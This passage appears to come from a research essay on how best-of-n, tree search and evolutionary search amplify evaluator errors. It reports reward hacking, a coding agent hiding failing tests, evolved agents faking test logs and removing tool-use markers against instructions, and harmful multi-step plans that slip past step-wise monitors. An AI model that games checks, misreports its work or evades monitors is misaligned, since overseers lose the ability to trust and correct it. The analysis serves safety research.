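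Comparing best-of-n only with single answers can also hide a drop in accuracy from an earlier peak. Yu and colleagues tested best-of-n with OASST on a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On school math, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on a harder math test, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on a set of difficult reasoning problems. Pessimistic scoring, which marks down unfamiliar answers, reduced all three drops.

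Faria and Smith (2025) explain in *Sample, Don't Search* that more samples eventually cause trouble because best-of-n moves further from the proposer as n grows, rather than converging on a fixed target distribution. Under strong assumptions, including roughly normal scores with standard deviation σ, it resembles KL-regularized training with a penalty β that shrinks as n increases. Their formula gives β of about 0.42σ for 100 samples and 0.27σ for 10,000. A developer who increases n to get a better answer therefore also weakens the penalty that keeps the output close to the proposer.

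### A contest between the highest scores

The highest score in a large sample depends heavily on how widely the scores vary. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use this fact to explain why accuracy can rise and then fall. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly

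$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

The mean matters most in a small sample, but the standard deviation matters more as n grows. If correct answers score higher on average and wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at about n* samples, where

$$\ln n^*=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

and c stands for correct and w for wrong. Suppose that correct answers have a mean one point higher and a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, they catch up at about 268,000 samples. With 1.3, they catch up at about 260, and with 1.5, at about seven. If correct answers have the higher mean and vary at least as much as wrong ones, accuracy tends to 100% as n grows.

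Yano and colleagues checked this account on 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and programming, using six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each pair. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the pattern that leads to overoptimization.

Harmless and harmful candidates can compete in the same way. Suppose the evaluator gives harmful candidates lower scores on average, but scores them less consistently. Harmless candidates have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while harmful candidates' scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. One candidate in a thousand is harmful.

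| Candidates kept | Share of all candidates | Harmful share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.1% |
| Score above 0 | about half | 0.06% |
| Score above 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.3% |
| Score above 3 | 1 in 730 | 1.7% |
| Score above 4 | 1 in 26,000 | 16% |
| Score above 5 | 1 in 610,000 | 83% |

Mild selection makes this system safer than a single sample, but strong selection makes it much more dangerous. The change comes later because harmful candidates are rare. A fuller version of Yano and colleagues' equation, which accounts for how common each kind of answer is, gives a crossover at about 56,000 samples. Confirming that the evaluator usually gives harmful candidates low scores would not warn a developer of this change.

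### Light and heavy tails

A score can also be high because of one enormous error. The risk of this depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Extreme errors are very rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, but more likely in a heavy-tailed one, where their probability falls more slowly than any exponential function.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models each score as the candidate's true value plus an error. If the value and the error are independent and have the same normal distribution around zero, candidates that score 10 have an average true value of 5. On average, half of any increase in score is an increase in true value, so stronger selection keeps finding better candidates.

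Suppose instead that an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, while true value still follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of an error above 10 is one in a thousand, but the probability of a true value above 10 is about one in 10²³. Almost every candidate with a score above 10 is therefore an ordinary candidate with a huge error. Kwa and colleagues prove that with independent errors of this kind, the average true value of candidates above a threshold approaches the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

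A limit on KL divergence does little to prevent this. In the example, errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising this probability to one in a thousand would increase the average score by more than 1, with a KL divergence from the base distribution of only about 0.013 nats. Best-of-n protects better against such errors because it makes no candidate more than n times as likely. With 100 samples, the probability would rise to at most one in ten million.

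The word "catastrophic" overstates the theorem. With independent errors, the selected candidate becomes no better or worse than an ordinary sample, as in the second row of the first table. Selection raises the probability of harm above p only if the evaluator somehow favors harmful candidates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes a similar distinction between a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimization is useless for the true goal, and a strong version, in which it is harmful.

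*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true value. In one of its examples, optimizing the score drives the expected true value toward its minimum of zero, and the value falls faster when the errors have lighter tails. Light tails are therefore reassuring only if the errors are independent of true value. That is doubtful in the coding example, because deleting the tests both does the harm and produces the high score.

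Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They then searched with an optimizer for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequences were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. A search that samples from the proposer would practically never find them. But 16,000 samples are too few to detect much rarer errors, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value.

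Tails also vary widely between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated them for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers each. The paper uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, to mean that many candidates score close to the maximum. Picking the highest score then gains little and risks selecting the evaluator's mistakes. Strong selection is more useful when high scores are rare. In the paper's experiments with up to 1,024 samples, best-of-n typically improved true quality at first and then reduced it, so a number of samples that suits one prompt may be too many for another.

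In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the extreme case of a highly capable agent that finds the best possible policy according to a fixed, imperfect score. They give conditions under which this leads to catastrophe even though random or simple behavior is safe. For example, an agent that maintained an energy grid's software by acting at random would struggle to get even one change accepted, whereas a highly capable one could do enormous damage. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can produce valuable outcomes. In best-of-n, the number of samples is such a limit, but a developer who doesn't know which harms the score misses cannot calculate the right number.

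### When selection makes the system safer

By the same mathematics, selection can also reduce the risk of harm. If 1% of candidates are harmful and the evaluator always ranks them last, drawing two candidates instead of one cuts the probability of a harmful result from one in 100 to one in 10,000. A developer with such an evaluator can therefore improve safety by drawing more samples.

An evaluator that makes mistakes can still help. *T1* (2025) proves for a simple problem that best-of-n becomes more likely to return a correct answer as the evaluator gets better at rejecting wrong ones. In that problem, half of the answers are correct and the evaluator only passes or fails each one. Suppose it passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, and the search chooses at random among the answers that pass. The chance of returning a correct answer is 50% with one sample, 70% with two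 and almost 90% with many. If the evaluator rejects 99% of wrong answers instead, the chance with many samples rises to about 99%.

More samples never make this system worse, because a wrong answer that passes has no advantage over a correct one. A finer scoring scale can remove that protection. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand is harmful, and that the evaluator ranks 98% of the harmful ones last but scores the other 2% above everything else. The search selects a harmful candidate about 0.02% of the time with ten samples, 0.1% with 50, and 2% with 1,000. A single sample is harmful 0.1% of the time, so the search is safer only below about 50 samples. In general, when harmful candidates are rare and the ones the evaluator misses get the top scores, a search over n samples is safer than a single sample only if the evaluator misses fewer than one in n harmful candidates. An evolutionary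 search may be even less safe, because it can build on any loophole it finds.

A developer can also subtract a penalty for harm from the score, but the penalty has to be large enough to change the ranking. If honest patches score 97.5% and deletions score 100%, a one-percentage-point penalty still leaves deletions ranked above honest patches, while a five-point penalty ranks every detected deletion below them. Neither penalty affects deletions that the evaluator fails to detect.

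*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that how far a search falls short depends on both the proposer's coverage of good answers and the evaluator's ROC curve, which shows what share of bad answers it accepts at each rate of accepting good ones. A strict evaluator therefore helps little if the proposer almost never writes a good answer.

Better evaluators also need more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model approach with a judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those comparisons. The improvement in true quality grew roughly in proportion to

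$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimization brings no more improvement. Increasing the data from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 11%.

These experiments measured the average quality or accuracy of answers, and none tested whether an evaluator could recognize rare harmful actions. Recognizing them is harder to learn from ordinary samples, which contain few examples, and harder to check. To show with 95% confidence that an evaluator misses fewer than one harmful candidate in 100, a developer needs to test it on about 300 harmful candidates with no misses. If one candidate in a thousand is harmful, collecting that many from the proposer takes about 300,000 samples. The developer could write the harmful examples instead, but they might not resemble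 the ones a search would find.

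## Harmful plans made of acceptable steps

The limit of n times p applies to a search that selects once, among complete candidates. Tree search selects after every step, so it can reach plans that best-of-n would almost never find. But the evaluator then judges each step before the rest of the plan exists, and a plan can do harm that none of its steps would do alone.

The coding agent, for example, can get its test suite to pass without deleting the three failing tests. It moves them into a folder for slow tests, changes the settings so that slow tests run only once a week, and runs the suite. Programmers often have good reasons to make either change, but here the two together hide the fault almost as well as deleting the tests would.

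### How selection at every step multiplies

When a search chooses among n candidates at each of T steps, the limit of n on the likelihood ratio applies to every step in turn, and the limits multiply:

$$\frac{Q(a_1,\dots,a_T)}{P(a_1,\dots,a_T)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}{P(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}\;\le\;n^T.$$

Suppose that a harmful plan has ten steps, and that the proposer suggests each one a quarter of the time once it has taken the earlier ones. None of the steps is unusual, but the whole plan has a probability of 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Now let the search draw four candidates at every step, and let the evaluator prefer the harmful plan's next step whenever it appears. That step appears among the four with a probability of 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, and this happens ten times in a row with a probability of

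$$(1-0.75^4)^{10}\approx 0.022.$$

The search therefore follows the harmful plan in about 2.2% of runs, more than 23,000 times the base rate. Under the formula, the plan could become up to 4¹⁰ times as likely, or about a million, if each step became four times as likely, but each step here becomes only 2.7 times as likely.

The table compares this search with one that draws the same number of candidates, each a whole plan, and selects once. In both searches, the evaluator always ranks the harmful option first.

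| Candidates at each of ten steps | Total candidates | Harmful plan, selecting at every step | Harmful plan, selecting once among whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| 4 | 40 | 2.2% | 0.004% |
| 8 | 80 | 35% | 0.008% |
| 16 | 160 | 90% | 0.015% |

Picking the best of 40 whole plans means generating 400 steps, ten times as much text as picking the best of 4 options at every step. Yet it is nearly 600 times less likely to return the harmful plan, and would need about 23,600 plans to reach the same probability.

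KL divergence captures little of this difference. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that each selection among n candidates adds at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats on average. The limit is 6.4 nats for ten selections among four candidates, less than two and a half times the 2.7 nats for one selection among 40.

Developers select at every step because this finds good plans efficiently, and it finds harmful plans efficiently for the same reason. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains that long texts tend to have an average reward close to the mean because their better and worse parts balance out. Best-of-n over whole texts therefore needs exponentially more samples as the texts get longer. In the ten-step example, suppose the score is the number of steps that match the plan. Best-of-4 at every step scores 6.8 on average, and best-of-40 over whole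 plans scores about 5.7. The averages differ by only about one step, but selecting at every step is nearly 600 times as likely to match the whole plan.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on 1,024 prompts, choosing among four candidates for every block of 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 whole responses of 256 tokens. The blockwise method makes 16 choices per 256-token response, so it can make a response up to 4.3 billion (4^16) times as likely as it was under the model alone, compared with at most 16 times for best-of-16.

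The larger limit matters when the harm depends on a particular combination of steps. If an agent instead fixes ten unrelated bugs, and each fix may do harm regardless of the others, selection multiplies the expected harm from each fix by at most n, so the expected total also rises by at most a factor of n.

For such combinations, the risk is at most n^T times p, where p is now the base probability of a harmful plan. With four candidates at each of ten steps, this bound is below 1% only if p is below about one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take more than 300 million runs without a harmful plan. With 30 steps, the multiplier is above 10¹⁸, and no practical amount of testing would be enough.

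Carey applies the theory of quantilizers to multi-step tasks by treating the agent's whole policy, its rule for acting in every situation, as a single action. The limit of 1/q then applies once, to the policy, so it isn't multiplied across steps. This keeps Taylor's guarantee for a system that ranks whole policies, but it doesn't help with one that selects at every step.

### What the evaluator has to foresee

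To reach 2.2%, the evaluator must prefer the right step ten times, starting early in the plan. It can do this without foresight if each step raises the score by itself. Each time the coding agent moves a failing test out of the suite, the pass rate of the remaining tests goes up. An evaluator that scores plans only by the current pass rate will therefore favor moving all three failing tests, one at a time.

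Other harmful plans raise the score only at the end, so the evaluator has to score an unfinished plan by where it is likely to lead. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* cites an argument that unfinished text should be scored this way, with a value function, which in its simplest form gives the expected final score if the proposer continues from that point. An evaluator can learn a value function from records of finished runs, or estimate the value by having the proposer complete the plan several times and averaging the final scores. The evaluator needs no description of the harm. If runs that began by creating a new folder for slow tests usually ended with a perfect score, the evaluator will score that step highly.

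But this kind of value function gives very little credit to the early steps of a rare plan. After the first of the ten steps, the proposer would complete the harmful plan only once in 262,000 attempts, so even a large reward at the end hardly changes the expected score. After the eighth step, it would complete the plan once in 16 attempts. The evaluator might therefore score the plan's steps about the same as the alternatives at first, and higher only toward the end. The table shows what happens to best-of-4 in that case.

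| Steps at which the evaluator favors the harmful plan | Probability of the whole plan |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% |
| Last 2 | 0.0007% |
| Last 4 | 0.005% |
| Last 6 | 0.04% |
| Last 8 | 0.3% |
| All 10 | 2.2% |

So the full effect requires either unusually good foresight or steps that each look attractive on their own. But foresight over just the last four steps is enough to make the harmful plan more likely than it is under best-of-40 selection over whole plans.

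An evaluator that recognizes a harmful step can also make the plan much less likely. If it ranks that step last, the search takes the step only when all four candidates contain it, which happens 0.4% of the time. Ranking one of the ten steps last cuts the risk of the harmful plan from 2.2% to about 0.013%. Ranking two of them last makes the plan slightly less likely than it would be with no selection.

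The source of the evaluator's foresight therefore matters. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in reinforcement learning and defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through at least two steps that are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient". In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training gives the tests credit for the reward the code later earns, so the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

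The MONA method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer estimates it will be later, without seeing what follows. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward than the ordinarily trained model but did much better on the separate tests. When the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return.

A tree search could score its steps in the same way. A step would then get credit for a later payoff only if the overseer could see why the step should help, so a harmful plan that depended on an obscure connection between steps would lose its advantage. But the search would also miss good plans that the overseer did not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players before they recognized it as brilliant. The method also does not prevent harm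 from a single step that the overseer wrongly approves.

### Plans that follow the rules and defeat their purpose

A check on each step can let a harmful plan through even without selection. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses "safety drift" for a sequence in which every action appears safe in its immediate context but the whole sequence violates a safety property. Its example is an agent that reads an internal document and then sends an email. Each action is safe alone, but together they leak data if the document contains credentials. This risk does not depend on how rare the sequence is.

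In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would write plans that comply with a set of rules while defeating their purpose. They built SocioHack, which contains 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real rules and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic systems with planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 are versions of the synthetic ones set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

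In each system, the model reads the rules, its role and the scoring criteria, then writes a plan for obtaining a high score. The prompt does not tell it to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the plan. It identifies which actions the plan involves, estimates their consequences from a description the first model never sees, and calculates the score. It also judges whether the plan exploits a loophole that one of the removed amendments had closed.

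The best-of-n test is the most relevant to a search with fixed weights. In it, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with downloadable weights, wrote 60 plans for each system without any training or feedback. The researchers compared this with three other methods, each also limited to 60 plans: repeatedly prompting the model with a growing list of closed loopholes, evolutionary search, and reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of loopholes each method found.

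| Method | Historical systems | Synthetic systems | Fictional systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, fixed weights | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting, fixed weights | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, fixed weights | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

These figures count a loophole as found if any of the plans exploits it, so they do not show how often the highest-scoring plan would exploit one. But the first strategy that best-of-n found in each historical system already covered 33.75% of the loopholes on average. Such plans are not in the tail of the proposer's distribution, so a search can find them in a few samples.

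The untrained model almost never refused to write such plans when asked for a high score, but it often refused when Liu and colleagues told it to "hack this system and find a loophole". Asking the model to reason step by step reduced refusals on the historical systems. The model refused many more requests about the synthetic systems than about the fictional ones, although their loopholes were the same. Besides mentioning loopholes, the direct request left out the scoring criteria that the ordinary prompt included, so either change could have affected the refusals. Still, a developer who measured how often the model refused direct requests would have learned little about the plans it wrote when asked for a high score.

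Training added less than eight percentage points on the historical systems, and best-of-n did better than the trained model on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues also added a KL penalty to the training in three of the historical systems. Average recall, the share of loopholes found, was 70% without the penalty and between 67% and 73% with it. This makes sense if the starting model already writes exploitative plans, because a penalty for moving away from that model would not discourage them.

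### The airline plan

Liu and colleagues describe in detail one plan that the model produced after reinforcement learning. The task was to reach a destination as cheaply as possible. The traveler earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The airline could suspend the frequent-flyer accounts of customers who broke its terms.

The plan recommends comparing itineraries with several segments, including "hidden city" tickets, where the traveler books a flight beyond the real destination and leaves at the layover. It advises booking seven to 16 weeks ahead and comparing total costs, including fuel surcharges. It tells the traveler to bring only carry-on luggage, since the airline would send checked bags to the final city on the ticket. It also says to leave frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings, which makes the skipped segment harder to detect. The judge matched this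 one plan to nine of the ten amendments for the airline system.

Packing light and leaving out a frequent-flyer number are both ordinary, and their purpose becomes clear only alongside the hidden-city ticket. A reviewer with the full text could easily see what the plan does, because it mentions that kind of ticket openly. This would be harder for a monitor that checked the choice of luggage and the booking as separate actions.

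In their discussion, Liu and colleagues say that monitoring outcomes matters most for agents, whose plans may become harmful only when several "individually permissible actions" are combined. They did not test this interpretation. The model wrote each plan in one go, and nobody rated the steps separately or had the model choose them one at a time. SocioHack shows that a model will write exploitative plans without being asked to, but not that the same model would have approved every step while rejecting the whole plan.

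The harm was also fairly mild in many cases. A judge model gave the trained model's plans for the historical systems an average severity of 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 4. Some people would not object to a hidden-city ticket, and a developer may not have trained the model to avoid suggesting one.

Because language models acted as both simulator and judge, the researchers checked them against people. The judge agreed with the final human label on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and amendments. Annotators accepted the simulator's interpretation of a plan's actions in about 90% of their judgments. The model that wrote the plans could barely predict which of two plans the simulator would prefer, which makes it less likely that the plans merely exploited quirks in the simulator. None of these checks shows that a plan would work against a real airline or regulator.

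The model may have read about the historical loopholes during training, since all of them were public. Memory is a less convincing explanation for the results on the fictional systems, where best-of-n did even better. However, the researchers had built each of those systems around a loophole.

### Asking the proposer about the whole plan

A defender of the original argument can accept all this and add a step in which the proposer reviews the complete plan before the system acts. Safety then depends on which plans the model approves rather than on what it is likely to write. A model that would create a folder for slow tests and change a schedule might still reject the complete plan because the two changes together hide a fault.

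SocioHack includes a partial test of this reply. Liu and colleagues asked the model to critique complete plans that reinforcement learning had found, and it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It did well on plans with explicit legal or ethical language but often missed those that relied on ambiguous procedures or on how institutions interact. The model saw each plan in full, so its failures cannot come from seeing only one step. Some may reflect a different standard for what counts as exploitative, since a model can understand a plan to save money on flights and see nothing wrong with it.

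A review that catches 37% of harmful plans gives little protection against selection at every step. If it caught the same share in the ten-step example, and the system discarded every flagged run, the risk would fall from 2.2% to 1.4%. To match the 0.004% risk of best-of-40 over whole plans, the review would have to catch more than 99.8% of harmful plans. The 37% figure comes from one model and one kind of plan, so a stronger reviewer, or one looking for more obvious harm, might do much better.

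Where a system asks for the review also affects the result. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate actions for risk or correctness. The action appeared either in a new conversation, as material from the user, or as something the model had just written. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own work.

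In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated them. When a model rated its patches in a fresh conversation, it ranked a working patch above a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. The model's bias toward its own work was larger for faulty patches, which a review needs to catch. In another setting, this bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code.

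Some individual ratings changed much more. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The ratings depended on whether the action appeared in the model's side of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference by itself, and giving it more room to reason did not consistently help.

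Tree search can easily run into this problem, because the simplest design asks the model to rate steps in the same conversation where it has just written them. Khullar and colleagues note that the failure is relatively easy to avoid by moving the transcript and the action into a new context. They also warn that the bias often disappears when a model rates another model's work. A developer who tests the reviewer on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own plans. Their experiments mostly involved single actions, and they say it is unclear how strong the effect would be in long, realistic tasks.

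A reviewer that uses the same model as the proposer is not independent of it, even in a fresh conversation. *OperAItor* (2026) studies agents that respond to faults in chemical plants. In one configuration, a second call to the same model reads the proposed commands, the state of the plant, the diagnosis and the permitted limits, then accepts or rejects the proposal before it reaches the plant. The study warns that using the same model family for both jobs may lead to correlated errors. For example, if the proposer wrongly treats closing a certain valve as safe, the reviewer probably will too.

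In this configuration, the system returns rejected proposals to the agent with feedback, and the agent can try again. If no proposal passes within the permitted number of attempts, the system takes no new action. Retrying helps when an acceptable plan exists, but it also gives harmful plans more chances to get through, because the agent is now searching for a plan that the reviewer will pass. Suppose every plan the agent can find for a task is harmful and the reviewer misses 63% of harmful plans. If its verdicts are independent, the chance that a harmful plan passes is 63% with one attempt and 95% with up to three.

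*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) separates planning from checking more carefully. Before the planner starts, a verification agent looks for hazards in combinations of individually acceptable parts and checks whether the goal itself would bring about a harmful state. It then judges every candidate plan against a set of rules. The planner has to explain how its plan avoids each harm, but the verification agent never receives this explanation, so a persuasive argument cannot make up for an unsafe plan. If a plan fails, the verification agent identifies the safe part at its beginning, which the planner can keep when it revises the rest.

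None of these studies tested the reply directly. A direct test would build plans by selecting at every step, then show each complete plan to the same proposer in a fresh conversation and count how many harmful ones it rejected. It would also record whether the proposer approves each step, to measure how often it approves every step of a plan that it rejects as a whole.

### Reviewing a plan before it takes effect

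Reviewing a whole plan can prevent harm only if the plan is complete before anyone carries it out. This is possible when a search writes plans as text or tries out patches in an isolated copy of a project, but not when an agent sends emails or changes settings as it goes. *PASTABench* (2026) notes that checks on individual steps miss risks that build up over a sequence, while a verdict on the finished sequence comes too late for anyone to intervene. It proposes that a monitor make a new decision after every step, and it provides 1,139 multi-turn sequences for testing such monitors.

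*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) proposes a monitor called TACIT, which reads a model's internal states and can score a sequence that is still in progress. In one of its examples, a patient asks an agent to optimize the settings of a neural implant. The dashboard shows that the patient is having headaches and muscle twitches, but the agent still changes three settings without authorization and tells the patient only afterward. The symptoms make these changes alarming, so a monitor that checked only the request and the new values could miss the danger. A review after the agent's report would come too late to stop the changes.

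A plan written as text can be reviewed before it runs, but the reviewer has to predict what it will do. *OperAItor* calls its model-based check a "linguistic review" because the reviewer reads a description and does not simulate the plant. A simulation can reveal effects that the text does not mention, if it covers them and someone checks for them. In the coding example, a test run of the complete plan would show the suite passing. To find the problem, the reviewer would have to compare the list of tests before and after, and notice that the three "slow" tests are the three that used to fail.

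## What changes when winning candidates are fed back to the model

The bounds in the earlier sections depend on the probabilities the proposer gives its outputs on a particular prompt. An evolutionary search keeps rewriting the prompt, so each round samples from a new base distribution that depends partly on the evaluator. Training the model on its winning candidates changes its distribution on every prompt.

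### Why a bound on the first prompt stops applying

Suppose the coding agent cannot find the fault, so its genuine attempts at a fix leave three of the 40 tests failing. On the original prompt, 5% of its patches contain a trick that returns the expected answer for one of the three failing inputs, and these patches pass 38 tests. One patch in 10,000 uses the trick on all three inputs and passes all 40 tests. A developer who draws 100 patches from this prompt has about a 1% chance of getting one that fakes all three answers.

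Suppose the search instead generates its 100 patches in ten rounds of ten, with the best patch so far included in each new prompt. Suppose also that once the prompt shows the trick working on one input, 20% of the agent's revisions extend it to the other two. Each round has a 40% chance of producing the partial trick, and once that has happened, each later round has an 89% chance of completing it. The search ends with a completely faked patch about 99% of the time, although the model's weights and the number of samples are unchanged.

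A valid bound still exists. Write C_t for the prompt in round t, n_t for the number of candidates the search draws from it, and p(C) for the probability that a candidate drawn from prompt C is harmful. Then

$$\Pr(\text{any harmful candidate})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t n_t\,p(C_t)\Big],$$

where the average is over all the prompts that the run might produce. In the example, p(C) is one in 10,000 at the start and 20% after the partial trick appears. The developer can measure the first number in advance, but the later prompts contain code that nobody has written yet. Measuring p on a random sample of prompts doesn't solve this, because an evaluator that rewards tricks will fill the prompts with tricks.

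Such a jump is realistic, since the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Feedback moves the model toward whatever the evaluator has rewarded, so it can also make a search safer. An honest repair in the prompt probably makes further honest repairs more likely.

### AlphaEvolve and the effect of one sentence

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, shows how much the prompt can matter. It runs the evolutionary cycle described earlier, with an evaluator and written advice that the user supplies. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several.

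In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, the model writes a program that searches for the mathematical object the user wants, rather than writing the object itself. The program starts from the best object found so far and runs within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, so a single call to the model can set off a search through millions of constructions. The base distribution covers the search programs but gives little information about what they will find, so an ordinary program can return a highly unusual object. AlphaEvolve routinely hands the work to a maximizer, which in the theory of quantilizers was a danger that an unusual action might bring about.

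In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for Nikodym sets that were as small as possible. These sets are built from a square grid of q² points, with coordinates from a finite number system of q elements. A Nikodym set is a collection of these points such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of about a million.

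Georgiev and colleagues then ran the experiment again and told the system that the better size was possible, but not how to reach it. It immediately found collections that left out a small constant times q^(3/2) points, and it eventually found several that matched the known result. The hint may have helped the model recall a published construction, and the researchers describe one comparison rather than repeated runs. Still, the experiment suggests that failing to find something under one prompt is poor evidence that the model would fail under a slightly different one. Including earlier winners' scores in the prompt could have a similar effect on later rounds, because the model could infer from a high score that such a score is attainable, even if it came from a loophole.

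Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the problem setup. They do not say how often this happened. One cause was an evaluator that checked a global condition only approximately. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it at only a thousand points, a search may find a function that is negative between them. In mathematics, a more exact check afterwards can expose such a result, but many of the tasks people give to agents have no exact check.

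### A perfect score without a repair

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) feeds whole agents back to the model. The system starts with a simple coding agent made of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model whose weights stay fixed, and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent agent from an archive. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to make a new agent. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be picked as parents, but any agent in the archive can be picked.

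After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two control versions did worse, one in which the original agent made every modification and one that kept only the latest working agent. The improvements also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

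One of the evolved features was itself a search, in which later agents made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best. A developer who counts only the agents in the archive would miss these attempts, so the n in the best-of-n bound can grow without anyone deciding to raise it.

The agents also sometimes pretended to use their tools. In one case, an agent wrote a fake log showing that its tests had passed, though it had never run them. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains that the log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later wrongly treated its changes as tested. This feedback happened within a single agent's work, and no evaluator chose what to show it.

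Zhang and colleagues then had the system evolve agents that would not fake tool use. They checked for this using markers that the agent's program added to its record whenever it really used a tool. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached the maximum score of 2.0, but it had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and still faked tool use. Another agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem. An evaluator that picks the highest score would choose the agent that removed the markers. The rule for choosing parents would tend to favor that agent too, so its descendants could start without the markers.

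The perfect score took only two modifications, so it did not require many rounds of feedback. A search that drew many pairs of modifications independently might also have found it. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see that code. They discovered this case because the archive records every change. In the main runs, they found no evidence of harmful behavior.

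### How much of the program the model may rewrite

A developer can limit what the model may change in each round. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three open evolutionary systems to ten problems in computer systems research. They found that the model exploited the evaluator more often and more subtly when it was allowed to rewrite whole files than when it was limited to small edits to marked parts of the code.

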